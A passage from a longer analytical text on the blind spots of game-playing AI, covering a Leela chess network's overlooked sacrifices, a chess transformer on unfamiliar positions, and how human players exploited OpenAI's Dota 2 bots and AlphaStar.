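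In this experiment, the network had already done most of the calculation behind the sacrifice but overruled it, and changing how its last layers weighed that calculation against safety was often enough to correct its choice. If the network had lacked the idea, its layers shouldn't contain the rest of the winning line, and a general push away from caution shouldn't so often produce the right move. In that case, the natural remedy would be more or different training examples.

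The 71.7% may still overstate how often this happens. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the ordinary set that no layer had solved, so the push must do more than restore forgotten solutions. Puzzles reward aggression, and a network that gives less weight to threats will find more sacrifices whether or not it had already worked them out. The evidence that the network rejects a solution it has already found in favor of a safer move is therefore strongest for the puzzles where the look-ahead tests also showed an effect.

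The failure seems to come from the positions the network trained on, not from its training objective. Leela's policy learns to match the share of visits that the search gives each move. When the researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network the solution. They conclude that such positions probably never came up in training, and that the network applied a habit that works well elsewhere. A network trained on too narrow a range of positions can therefore calculate the right move and still choose a different one.

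With enough simulations, the full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more simulations than it would if it took its policy from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, however, the last layer helps the search.

These findings may not apply to fortresses. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so the error was in the policy. But in the Penrose position, AlphaZero's value was wrong as well. A similar experiment on fortresses would have to check whether a middle layer evaluates the position as a draw before later layers change the evaluation to a loss.

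### Retraining towards the second choice

Adjusting the network's internal numbers is an awkward way to repair it permanently. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) instead retrained a released Leela transformer to play better without search. It played games against itself, choosing moves directly from its policy, and learned from its own estimates of the winning chances after each move.

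Simple self-play of this kind narrowed the network's play. It ended up following a single line in the opening, and its chance of playing out a complete checkmate in five fell to 7% of what it had been. A move that the policy stops playing earns no more rewards, so training can't bring it back. The researchers therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had considered:

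D = Σ p_old(m) · ln(p_old(m) / p_new(m))

If the old policy gave a move 30% and the new one gives it 0.3%, that move adds about 1.4 to the penalty. If the old policy gave it 0.1% and the new one gives it 0.001%, it adds only about 0.005. The penalty therefore helps preserve moves that were plausible under the old policy, but does little to stop the network from losing the rest.

After about 2,000 steps of retraining, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four from 77% to 81%. The network's playing strength without search stayed the same or rose slightly. In 71% of the original failures, the solution had been the policy's second choice. The retraining recovered such near misses but no solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

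Puzzle scores are also a poor guide to playing strength. The researchers trained another copy of the network on puzzles alone, and it made the largest gains in solving them but lost roughly 260 Elo. A network that attacks more will solve more puzzles but may lose more ordinary games, where the quiet move is usually right. This is a reason for caution about the steering result, because Sandmann and colleagues chose their settings by puzzle score.

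### Positions outside the training data

The fortress puzzles are strange partly because of the pieces on the board, such as Black's three dark-squared bishops in the Penrose position. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how a transformer handles unfamiliar combinations of pieces. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's moves in about 528 million positions. Before training, they removed every position where a side had two bishops on squares of the same colour or more pieces of one type than it starts with, about 0.4% of the data.

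They then tested the network on positions of the removed kinds and on others it could not have seen. The tests included positions from *Chess960*, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. Positions in an extreme set had two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
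| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network nearly always followed the rules, even though nothing in the program forced it to, so its knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to new boards. Its choice of moves carried over less well. Some of the drop is harmless, because many moves are equally good with three queens or at the start of a game, and the network can choose a different one from Stockfish without playing worse. In puzzles with unfamiliar pieces, where only one move works, it found Stockfish's move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% in ordinary puzzles.

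The network's drop in strength is clearer in whole games. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in normal chess and fifth in Chess960. In *Horde*, where one side has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a Stockfish adapted to that variant. As the side facing the pawns, it won 76 of 250 games, although it had never trained on a game that it could win by capturing all of the opponent's pieces. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that search explains part of the difference in Chess960, since Stockfish calculates there as it does in normal chess.

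This network is much weaker than Leela. It had a rating of about 1550 in fast games on Lichess, better than roughly half the players there, and it learned from Stockfish's choices instead of self-play. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current Leela network would judge three bishops of the same colour, but they show that a transformer can apply the rules in a position and still judge it badly.

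The network also had a weakness that opponents could exploit without unusual pieces. It received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It drew far more often against people and other programs on Lichess than against Stockfish, which can detect upcoming repetitions. More training would not fix this, because the network's input did not include earlier positions. Leela's networks receive the previous seven positions and a marker for each one that has occurred before.

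## The one-on-one Dota 2 bot of 2017

Unlike the chess engines, the bot that OpenAI built for one-on-one Dota 2 had no search to correct its network's mistakes. In August 2017 it beat several of the world's best players at a tournament, where visitors then found ways to beat it.

### One hero and one lane

OpenAI's bot could play only one-on-one matches, which some Dota 2 tournaments hold in addition to the usual five-a-side games. Both players used the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and stayed in the middle lane, according to Dot Esports.

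A lane is a path between the two bases. Every half-minute, a few soldiers set out from each side and walk down the lane until they meet. Each side also has three towers along the lane, which shoot at enemies. Heroes start at level 1 and grow stronger with experience. A player wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player*.

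Shadow Fiend's main weapon is a spell called a raze, which strikes a spot at a fixed distance in front of him. He has three, for short, medium and long range, so players have to judge distance precisely.

The bot received data about the heroes, the soldiers and the surrounding terrain through Valve's interface for bots, rather than reading the screen. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how it learned through self-play, with rewards for winning and for smaller things such as health and landing the final blow on enemy soldiers. OpenAI wrote a few dozen *item builds* (sets of purchases) for the training games and picked one for matches. The bot could learn to use these builds well but could not invent a new one.

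### Thirty games against professionals

On 8 July 2017 the bot barely won its first game against OpenAI's semi-professional tester, whose rating of 7,500 MMR put him above 99.99% of players. A month later OpenAI took it to The International, the annual Dota 2 championship in Seattle. OpenAI reported these results in a post on 16 August.

| Date | Opponent | Games, bot–human |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 3–0 |
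| Monday 7 August | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| Monday 7 August | CC&C | 3–0 |
| Wednesday 9 August | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| Thursday 10 August | SumaiL | 6–0 |
| Thursday 10 August | SumaiL, against Wednesday's version | 1–2 |
| Friday 11 August | Dendi, on the main stage | 2–0 |

Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* confirms the dates of the SumaiL and Dendi matches. The 1–2 score is an interpretation of OpenAI's remark that SumaiL "goes 2–1" against the older version, which most naturally means he won two of the three games.

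The humans therefore won three of the 30 games. *Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI's announcement on the day of the Dendi match, called the bot "undefeated against many top professionals including SumaiL". This was true of Thursday's version, but the announcement left out SumaiL's wins against Wednesday's version.

OpenAI tracked the bot's progress with a rating computed from games between its versions. The version that played Dendi won 60% of its games against the previous day's version. A rating like this measures a bot's average strength, not how easily an opponent could exploit it.

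### Pajkatt's magic wand

Pajkatt, a professional with a rating of 8,500, lost his first two games. In the third, he bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains a charge when an enemy hero casts a spell nearby, and its owner can use the charges to recover health. Pajkatt drew the bot into a fight, healed himself and won.

The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. None of the item builds on its list included an early wand, so no version of the bot had bought one in self-play, and Pajkatt had collected more charges than the bot had ever seen. Greg Brockman and Szymon Sidor, who worked on the bot at OpenAI, explained this on the Y Combinator podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). Brockman thought Pajkatt had sensed this weakness and was testing it on purpose.

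OpenAI added the early wand to the list, so that in training the bot would sometimes buy it and sometimes face it. The change was small, but a training run normally started from random play and lasted up to two weeks, and the match on the main stage was four days away. The team therefore modified the run already in progress. They worked through the night, with two people checking every change because they were too tired to rely on one person's check. Training resumed at 11 on Tuesday morning, less than a day after the loss.

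OpenAI reports no rematch with Pajkatt and does not say whether Arteezy, SumaiL or Dendi tried an early wand, so their defeats don't show that the repair worked. One indirect sign that it did is that SumaiL noticed the bot casting razes from where its opponent could not see it. A wand gains no charge from an unseen spell, a rule that OpenAI's team had not known. The bot probably learned this from games against opponents with wands, though some of the older builds may have included a wand later in the game.

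By Wednesday afternoon the same training run had given the bot a new habit of taking apparently needless damage at the start of the game. The semi-professional tester called it broken and attacked to show how easy it was to kill, but he lost five times before he worked out how to exploit the habit. The bot had learned to take damage to lure other versions of itself into attacking too early.

Arteezy was due three hours later. OpenAI combined two versions, using Monday's for the opening and the new one for the rest, and finished 20 minutes before he arrived. After three more hours of training, the new version had stopped the baiting and also beat Arteezy. Self-play could correct the baiting because versions of the bot were able to find the answer to it, but it could never have corrected the wand problem, because no version could buy an early wand until a person added it to the list.

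### How visitors beat the bot

OpenAI also let visitors play the bot on about 50 computers at the event and try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games. OpenAI doesn't say how many they won, but htxt (2017) reports that Valve offered 50 decorative sets for Shadow Fiend as prizes for beating the bot after the Dendi match, and that players had claimed them all by the end of the night.

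If every prize went to a different winning game, visitors won at least 50 games, or about 5% of 1,000. The share could be higher because the count stopped when the prizes ran out. Dot Esports points out that the visitors weren't professionals, but there were many of them, and anyone could copy a method that worked. OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three kinds.

A player can beat the bot without fighting it by leading its soldiers away. The player walks behind the bot's outer towers to where its soldiers set out. The soldiers chase a nearby enemy hero, so the player can lead them around the map and return for the next group. Four soldiers set out every half-minute, so two dozen are chasing the player after three minutes. The bot's side of the lane is then empty, and the player's own soldiers can walk up to its tower and slowly destroy it. htxt quoted one of the prize winners, who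 described the general strategy as taking the first tower.

In one strategy against the bot, the player starts with an orb of venom, which makes the player's attacks slow the enemy, and a wind lace, which makes the player faster. These items give a large speed advantage at level 1, so the player can catch the bot and kill it early. The player then has to use that lead to kill it a second time.

**Attacking at level 1.** The player hits the bot with three to five razes in quick succession while both heroes are still at level 1. Each raze lands at a fixed distance, so the player has to keep adjusting their position as the bot moves. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. This is the least clear case of a blind spot, because it took great skill at the kind of fighting the bot did best, and OpenAI doesn't say how often such attacks failed.

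Some unusual tactics failed. SirActionSlacks, a well-known figure among Dota 2 fans, tried to distract the bot with couriers, the animals that carry items to heroes, but the bot ignored them well enough to win.

### Why the bot failed

The wand almost certainly worked mainly because the bot's training distribution was narrow. The bot had played an enormous number of games, but none included that purchase. The orb of venom and wind lace may have worked for the same reason, although OpenAI doesn't say whether that pair was on the list.

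Self-play could in principle have found the tactic of leading the soldiers away, because it needed no special items. But a version of the bot that went behind the enemy towers would have missed out on gold and experience long before the tower fell. A bot exploring at random is unlikely to follow such a plan for several minutes, just as random exploration was unlikely to lead to mastery of air units in StarCraft II.

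OpenAI had already widened the training distribution in another way, by randomising the health, speed and starting level of units. Its first agent, in March 2017, beat other programs but got confused against people, and it began to beat humans only after this change. Later, when a test player was consistently beating the one-on-one bot, OpenAI increased the randomisation and he started to lose. This supports the narrow-training explanation more strongly than the wand does, because the added variety wasn't a copy of the test player's method.

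Visitors still won with a speed advantage, even though speed was one of the properties OpenAI had varied. The range of speeds may have been too small, or the bot may have learned to face faster opponents but not ones that also slowed it down.

Andreas Theodorou, a games researcher at the University of Bath, thought the bot was not "flexible enough" and told The Verge that players had won by playing "outside the box". The Verge's article, *Did Elon Musk's AI champ destroy humans at video games?*, adds that such strategies wouldn't have troubled a human opponent. That is easy to believe of the missing soldiers, since a person who knows what they are for would notice that none were arriving. It is less convincing for the level 1 attack, which would also kill many human players.

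The event doesn't show whether training on the wand prepared the bot for unusual purchases in general. OpenAI trained it on the wand on Monday night, and by the end of the week visitors were winning with another unfamiliar purchase. If they were playing the retrained version, the training had stopped only one exploit. But the researcher Irpan recalls that they played an older version, and OpenAI doesn't say which one it was.

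Search might have prevented some of these losses. Pajkatt's fight was short, and a program that could accurately simulate the next few seconds, including his healing, could have predicted its loss. The trick with the soldiers takes minutes to work, so a short search would miss it, much as a chess engine misses a draw 100 half-moves away.

A longer look-ahead would have been slow. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and each frame takes milliseconds to compute, while a chess program applies the rules in nanoseconds. Simulating one three-minute line of play, or 5,400 frames, would take more than five seconds even at one millisecond per frame. The program would also have to guess what the opponent was doing out of sight. OpenAI didn't try look-ahead search with the bot, so nobody knows how many of the exploits it would have stopped.

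### What OpenAI left unrepaired

The early wand is the only purchase that OpenAI reports adding in response to a loss. OpenAI wrote that fixing the weaknesses exploited by the visitors' three methods "would be similar to fixing the Pajkatt bug", but it didn't claim to have done so. Brockman told The Verge that the bot wouldn't fall for the same strategies twice once it had learned them. That is plausible for those exact strategies, but he gave no results from a retrained bot.

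OpenAI had turned to the five-on-five game, where it expected such surprises to be part of ordinary play. Sidor called that game "one giant exploit", because teams win by appearing where their opponents don't expect them. Adding builds to a list one at a time would not prepare a program for the five-on-five game.

Professionals kept playing the one-on-one bot after the tournament, and some of them beat it. According to Brockman and Sidor, one who had played hundreds of games was winning 20% or 30% of the time by November. Sidor said that this player had become essentially as good as the bot at its own style of play, rather than finding an exploit. The semi-professional tester also learned from the bot. He trailed Arteezy throughout one game but beat him with a strategy that he had often faced when playing the bot.

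Their results are weak evidence of whether the visitors' tricks still worked. Sidor thought professionals mostly weren't interested in such tricks, because they wanted practice that would help them against people. Dozens of them trained with the bot in the following months.

OpenAI (2019) later wrote that it had known the one-on-one bot "would be exploitable through clever strategies". It did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was, and in April 2019 it invited the public to find out.

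## OpenAI Five and the public Arena of 2019

OpenAI Five, the five-on-five successor to the one-on-one bot, lost three public games to strong human teams in August 2018. Eight months later it beat the reigning world champions, and OpenAI then let anyone play it online for three days. Humans won 42 of 7,257 games, and one team won ten of those 42. OpenAI switched the program off the next day, so it is not known whether more training would have stopped that team from winning.

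### How OpenAI trained the program

The training run began on 30 June 2018 and ended on 22 April 2019. Between 80,000 and 173,000 processor cores played games of Dota 2 and sent in their data after every 34 seconds of play. Other machines used the data to adjust the network with *Proximal Policy Optimization*. This method made the policy more likely to choose an action in similar situations if it had brought more reward than the network's prediction, and less likely if it had brought less. It also limited how far a single adjustment could change the policy. By April 2019 the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI.

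The program earned rewards for winning and also for smaller things such as collecting resources and killing enemy heroes, minus whatever the other team earned. Training discounts rewards that come later. A reward that arrives t seconds after an action counts for roughly

e^(−t/H)

of its full value, where H is called the *horizon*. OpenAI raised H from 60 to 840 seconds over the course of the run. With a 60-second horizon, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 1/22,000 of its value, so training can hardly credit the actions that led to it. With an 840-second horizon it counts for almost half. Berner and colleagues tested this by resuming the training of a skilled agent with different horizons. It won more often with longer ones, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tried, although the gains shrank.

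OpenAI also varied the training games to prepare the program for the many ways people play. It randomised health, speed and starting levels, as it had for the one-on-one bot, and picked the heroes and their lists of purchases at random. OpenAI explained in June 2018 that it assigned each hero to some of the map's three lanes at the start of a training game and penalised the hero for leaving them before a randomly chosen time.

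OpenAI Five's training covered the choice of heroes thoroughly. The final version's 17 heroes allow 4,900,896 different pairings of two teams. If every training game had lasted 45 minutes and used those 17 heroes, the program would have played each pairing about 100 times. But it always played against versions of itself, so its training covered far fewer of the possible ways to use the heroes.

OpenAI tried to widen the hero pool to 25 in late 2018. The program's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players within several weeks, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level by the next match. The rules also barred items that let one player control several units. In ordinary games, people often use these items to attack a lane far from their teammates. The ban therefore removed some of the tools for the strategy that later worked best against the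 program.

### The heroes that the audience picked

| Date | Opponents | Games, program–humans | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five expert players | 2–1 | 22, 25 and 36 minutes |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | 51 minutes |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 | 45 minutes |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | under 40 minutes |

The first match was a public benchmark against players in the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally, according to OpenAI (2018). According to GosuGamers, both sides chose from 18 heroes, two ordinary items were banned, and every player had a personal courier to bring items from the shop.

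Before a normal game, the teams take turns choosing heroes in what is called the *draft*. OpenAI Five had practised only with random heroes, so OpenAI wrote a separate drafting program in a week. The program used the network to predict the chance of winning from the opening moment of each of the 11 million possible pairings of line-ups. It then looked ahead through the remaining choices and picked the hero that gave the best predicted chance of winning against the opponents' strongest replies. The draft was the only part of a match where the system used search. After the first two drafts, the network predicted a 95% and a 76.2% chance of winning, and OpenAI Five won both games.

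For the third game, the audience chose the program's heroes and deliberately gave it a poor set. The network estimated the program's chance of winning at 2.9% before the start. The estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the humans won.

This defeat is weak evidence of a blind spot, because the network rated its position as nearly hopeless from the start and then lost. A chess engine facing a fortress, by contrast, wrongly rates its position as winning. The audience's hero picks had given the humans a large advantage, much like a chess engine giving odds. The network's estimate came from games against itself, so those heroes would usually have lost even with the program playing both sides.

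PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes weaknesses that the program showed even in a game it won in 24 minutes. When an opponent used a spell to block the path of one of the program's heroes, the hero stood still instead of trying to escape. The humans also got away several times by turning invisible, and the program did little to stop them. It often placed *wards*, stationary items that let a team see the area around them, in awkward and useless spots. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI knew about this weakness and was working on it.

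### Two losses at The International

Later that month, OpenAI Five lost both games it played at The International in Vancouver. The first was against paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, which had already been eliminated from the tournament. The second was against a team of Chinese stars, three of whom had played together before.

OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) states that OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI measured this. The claim is most likely based on the program's own estimate, made by a network trained on games between copies of the program. That estimate could be too high against people who save their strength for later or attack in ways the copies never do.

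Conditions had also changed since the benchmark. A third party chose the heroes, and each team shared one courier, which opponents could kill, instead of having one for each hero. The personal couriers had kept bringing the program's heroes items that restore health, which let them go on attacking when a normal team would have had to retreat and recover. OpenAI had trained the program with a single courier for only six days.

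OpenAI wrote that it didn't think the courier change had caused the losses, and that it thought the program needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripted parts. But it gave no evidence for ruling the courier out, and The Wire reported that the heroes kept playing as though items could reach them anywhere. If that is right, the program was still following habits it had learned under the old rule, as the narrow-training explanation would predict.

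The Wire also thought the heroes were reluctant to split up. A team that always moves together leaves most of the large map to its opponents. The program's heroes stayed together even when they had no need to, and the humans took advantage of this, although the program's coordination in big fights was flawless.

Another complaint was that the program wasted its strongest spells on opponents who were already nearly dead. This may not have been a mistake. Berner and colleagues write that the final version, which beat the world champions, also used slow-recharging spells more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Observers who compare a program with good human players will also notice differences that do no harm.

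### What OpenAI changed before the next match

OpenAI attributed most of the later improvement to longer training. By April 2019 the program had used eight times as much computing as the August version, and its experience had grown from about 10,000 years of play to 45,000. The new version beat the August version in 99.9% of games. That comparison favours the new version, because the games used the latest release of Dota 2 and the August version had trained on an earlier one.

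The engineers also changed the program while it trained, using a technique they called *surgery*. To give the network a new piece of information, they added the connections for it with a strength of zero. The enlarged network at first played exactly like the old one, and further training strengthened the new connections if they helped. OpenAI did this more than 20 times in ten months. Three days after the second loss, it used a version of the technique to enlarge the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million.

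In November and December, OpenAI improved the network's information about enemy heroes it had lost track of, and added information about lines of sight. In December it also gave the network control of *buybacks*, which a script had handled before. In a buyback, a player pays gold to bring a dead hero back immediately. OpenAI's first attempt made the program worse, because both sides in its training games misused buybacks so often that the rest of its strategy adapted to the misuse. The engineers then let the network control buybacks in a small share of games and slowly raised that share.

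The program's style also changed. Early in training it sought large group fights, and it fell far behind if the other team avoided them. Later it still relied on group fights when ahead, but avoided them and collected resources when behind.

None of the major changes that Berner and colleagues list targeted a particular human strategy, as the 2017 change for the early wand had. The August losses led OpenAI to build a stronger program in general, but eight more months of self-play could not show whether it had also become harder to exploit.

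### The match against OG

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Dotabuff (2019) credits most of the win to split-second decisions in fights, such as which enemy to attack and how long a hero could survive. It also points to buybacks, which revive a dead hero immediately in exchange for gold. People usually save the gold, but from about level nine the program bought back most of its heroes as soon as they died, which kept the team at full strength and ahead on experience.

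The program drafted its own heroes this time. In the first game, its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. The estimate dropped about five minutes into play, when OG quickly killed several of the program's heroes, but reached 95% after 18 minutes.

OG was not the strongest team at the time. Irpan notes that one ranking put it 11th, but he did not think this mattered much, because OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private series. Across all four series, it won eight games and lost none.

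After the match, the OG player N0tail said that his team would certainly win at least one game if it could play five more, and he believed it would win very reliably with 50. He later said that the program had exploitable flaws in how it handled *vision*, meaning what each team can see of the map. OG never got to play the 50 games, so this is only a professional's judgement after two defeats, though PC Gamer had described problems in the same area in August.

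### What the 99.4% counts

At the end of the match, OpenAI announced that the public could play the program. Two days later it wrote that it was retiring OpenAI Five as a competitor and described the public games as a final test. The OpenAI Five Arena ran from the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April. Any team of five people could sign up and play as often as it liked. Berner and colleagues write that the purpose was to find out whether creative or out-of-distribution play could consistently beat the program.

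| Result of a competitive game | Games |
|---|---|
| The program won and the humans played to the end | 4,075 |
| The humans abandoned the game | 3,140 |
| The humans won | 42 |
| Total | 7,257 |

OpenAI advertised a win rate of 99.4%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). That figure counts every abandoned game as a win for the program. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* paired the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which includes the abandoned games.

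OpenAI's method is defensible, since people mostly abandoned games they were losing. But some left for technical or personal reasons, and others left right after the draft because they didn't like their heroes. If the abandoned games had ended like the completed ones, humans would have won about 32 more. The program's true win rate against these players therefore probably lies between the two figures, and the difference is small.

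Both figures measure average strength, and they depend heavily on who turned up and how hard they tried. The 3,193 teams played only a little over two games each on average. According to GamesBeat, the teams that won at least once won 24% of their games, which implies that they played about 175 games in total. Berner and colleagues count 29 such teams, so they averaged about six games each. The other teams lost all of their roughly 7,080 games. Most teams therefore tried once or twice and gave up, and their games reveal little about what a determined opponent could do.

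One team won ten games and the other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. Engadget reported that three other teams won three games in a row, but the 28 teams would then have had at least 34 wins, not 32.

GamesBeat reports that 115 people with an average rating of 6,500 shared in a win. A year earlier, OpenAI had put a rating of 5,500 at the 99th percentile, so these were mostly very strong players. The 29 winning teams of five had 145 places, so some of the 115 must have won with more than one team, and the 29 teams' wins were not all independent discoveries.

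### How the winners did it

The program won the first 458 games or so. The first human victory came six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened. According to ONE Esports, Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes with 34 kills to 24. The kill count suggests that Alpha Red fought the program often and won many of the fights. The ONE Esports report gives no evidence of a particular exploit, and the team may simply have played very well.

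ONE Esports also mentions allegations of cheating on the human side, but doesn't say who made them, what the cheating was or whether they concerned Alpha Red. OpenAI included all 42 losses in its totals and mentioned no disqualified game. Without these details, the allegation is a rumour and no reason to discount the win.

According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins relied on *split-pushing*. Its players spread out, each attacking the enemy buildings along one lane, and avoided team fights. This made the program's greatest strength, winning team fights, much less useful.

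The team also stopped the program's soldiers before they reached the human base. Buildings take much less damage when the attackers have no soldiers nearby, a rule called *backdoor protection*, so the program's heroes could enter the base together and still damage it only slowly. Visitors had beaten the one-on-one bot in 2017 with a related trick, leading its soldiers away so that its lane was empty.

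The players used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack a building and leave before the program's heroes could catch them. The program was also slow to defend its ancient, the building whose loss ends the game. The players bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the ancient was exposed they destroyed it quickly.

This account comes from a single news report, which quotes none of the team's players and refers to no recording of a game. Berner and colleagues give the number of losses but don't describe how they happened. The claim about invisibility has the most independent support. PC Gamer had noted that weakness in August 2018, N0tail's remark about vision is consistent with it, and during the Arena Greg Brockman of OpenAI listed invisibility among the things the program still had to learn. The Wire's remark that the heroes wouldn't split up makes it plausible that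 split-pushing worked. The claims about soldiers and the ancient rest on ONE Esports alone.

The number of wins is better documented than the method. ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so if the streak is real, this team's chance was probably well above half once it had settled on its strategy. If the wins weren't consecutive, the evidence for that is weaker, because nobody published how many games the team lost.

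Such a streak was possible because OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Every team faced the same version, so a strategy that worked in one game would work in the next. WIN.gg also reports that only three teams had won after the first 1,000 games. If each of them had won once, humans won 0.3% of those games and about 0.6% of the rest. That would fit players getting better as they shared their findings on Reddit and Discord, but the counts are small and one team had a quarter of all the human wins.

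OpenAI Five beat OG twice, then lost ten times to a team that the reports don't name. OG would probably beat that team in an ordinary game. If so, the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, which Balduzzi and colleagues expect in games with hidden information.

### Was it easy to exploit?

Before the Arena, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick the program handled badly, and he expected the number of people trying to matter more than their skill. Somebody did find one, but skill seems to have mattered more than he expected, because nearly all the winners were experts and most of the 3,193 teams can't have been.

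GamesBeat quotes Brockman as saying that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written game bots suffer from. The results mostly support him. Players were openly comparing notes, yet at least 24 of the 29 winning teams won only once. An exploit that any competent team could use would have produced more repeat winners. But the event lasted only 78 hours, and a team that heard about the method on Sunday had little time to practise it.

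His claim is also narrower than it sounds, because an exploit that only experts can carry out is still an exploit. OpenAI had set out to learn whether anyone could beat the program reliably, and one team apparently could. The Arena showed that such an exploit was hard to find and use, and Timbers and colleagues propose measuring the weaknesses of strong programs in roughly those terms.

### Possible causes

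Training against itself is probably the best explanation for the split-pushing losses. The program won by grouping up and fighting, and its training opponents did the same because they were copies of it. It would rarely have faced a team that refused to fight for 40 minutes. OpenAI's lane assignments did force heroes apart in training, but only until some point in each game, and the opponents were still copies of the program.

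OpenAI Five's weakness against invisible heroes is harder to attribute to either its scripts or its training. In Dota 2, a team mostly detects invisible heroes with special items. A script decided what OpenAI Five bought and in what order, so the network couldn't buy more of those items when an opponent kept disappearing. Brockman acknowledged the general problem in a tweet quoted by ONE Esports: "scripted components are a clear weakness that won't change with training". But he counted invisibility among the things that the program could learn to handle. He may have meant that it could make better use of the items it already had, or stop chasing heroes that could vanish.

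If he was right, the program had eight times more training after August 2018 and still did not learn to defend against invisibility. Better information about enemy heroes out of sight didn't fix the weakness either. Copies of the program may have rarely used invisibility well, so that self-play gave it little practice at defending. Or the network may never have learned that an enemy it can't see could still be close by. To test which explanation was right, OpenAI would have had to train the program against opponents who used invisibility skilfully, then test it with heroes it hadn't practised against.

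Search would have helped with only some of this. The final attack on the ancient takes seconds, and a program that could simulate those seconds accurately might have sent its heroes home in time. But split-pushing wins over a whole game, which is much longer than any practical search could have looked ahead.

### Why nobody repaired it

OpenAI turned the program off on 22 April 2019, the day after the Arena closed. It had made no changes to the program during the event, and Berner and colleagues report no later changes that addressed the winners' methods. OpenAI therefore did not test a repair of even the weakest grade, either by replaying the ten-win strategy or by inviting the team back.

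Adding the Arena's games to the training data would hardly have been enough. At 45 minutes each, the 42 losses come to about 32 hours of play, while the program played itself for roughly 250 years a day. OpenAI would have needed many opponents that split up and avoided fights, just as it had needed copies of the one-on-one bot that bought early wands.

That summer, OpenAI trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. It wanted to measure how much time it had saved through "surgery", its method of continuing to train the same network after changes to the game or the model. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and it beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games.

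Rerun's results also show how harsh the strict measure of exploitability is. Perfect play would guarantee about 50 wins in 100 games. OpenAI Five won at most two in 100 against Rerun, at least 48 short, even though Rerun hadn't trained specifically to beat it. The public won about 1% of its completed games, which came nowhere near revealing a shortfall this large.

That result doesn't show that Rerun would have coped with split-pushing or invisible heroes, because Berner and colleagues tested it only against other programs. Rerun learned by the same kind of self-play and used the same scripts as OpenAI Five, so it may well have had the same blind spots.

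## MaNa's win over AlphaStar in January 2019

On 24 January 2019 Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish professional who plays as MaNa, beat AlphaStar in the first game it played before a live audience. He won by repeatedly threatening its base with the same small raid. A month earlier he had lost all five of his games against the program. DeepMind released recordings of the games, so outsiders could study how he won, but they could not do the same for the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times.

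### Ten wins in December

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players from Team Liquid, 5–0 each. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) dates the match against Dario "TLO" Wünsch to 12 December and the match against MaNa to a week later. DeepMind kept both results secret until the January broadcast.

Both sides played Protoss in every game, always on the same map. This handicapped TLO, who normally plays Zerg, but MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, recalled on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that he had expected AlphaStar to lose 5–0 even to TLO. He put MaNa about 1,000 rating points above TLO with Protoss, which he equated with a 99% chance of winning a game.

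Each man faced a different agent in every game. DeepMind ran its league for two weeks and drew the final agents from a Nash mixture, the combination of strategies that is hardest to exploit as a whole. In rock-paper-scissors, that mixture plays each move a third of the time. Nobody can gain an edge over it, but someone who finds out that a particular agent plays rock can beat that agent with paper. A StarCraft II player can discover an agent's plan by scouting, so the mixture protects a program less once the game is under way, unless the agent changes its plan.

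AlphaStar's five straight wins over MaNa are also weaker evidence of its strength than they look, because a player with a 45% chance of winning each game would lose five in a row about one time in 20.

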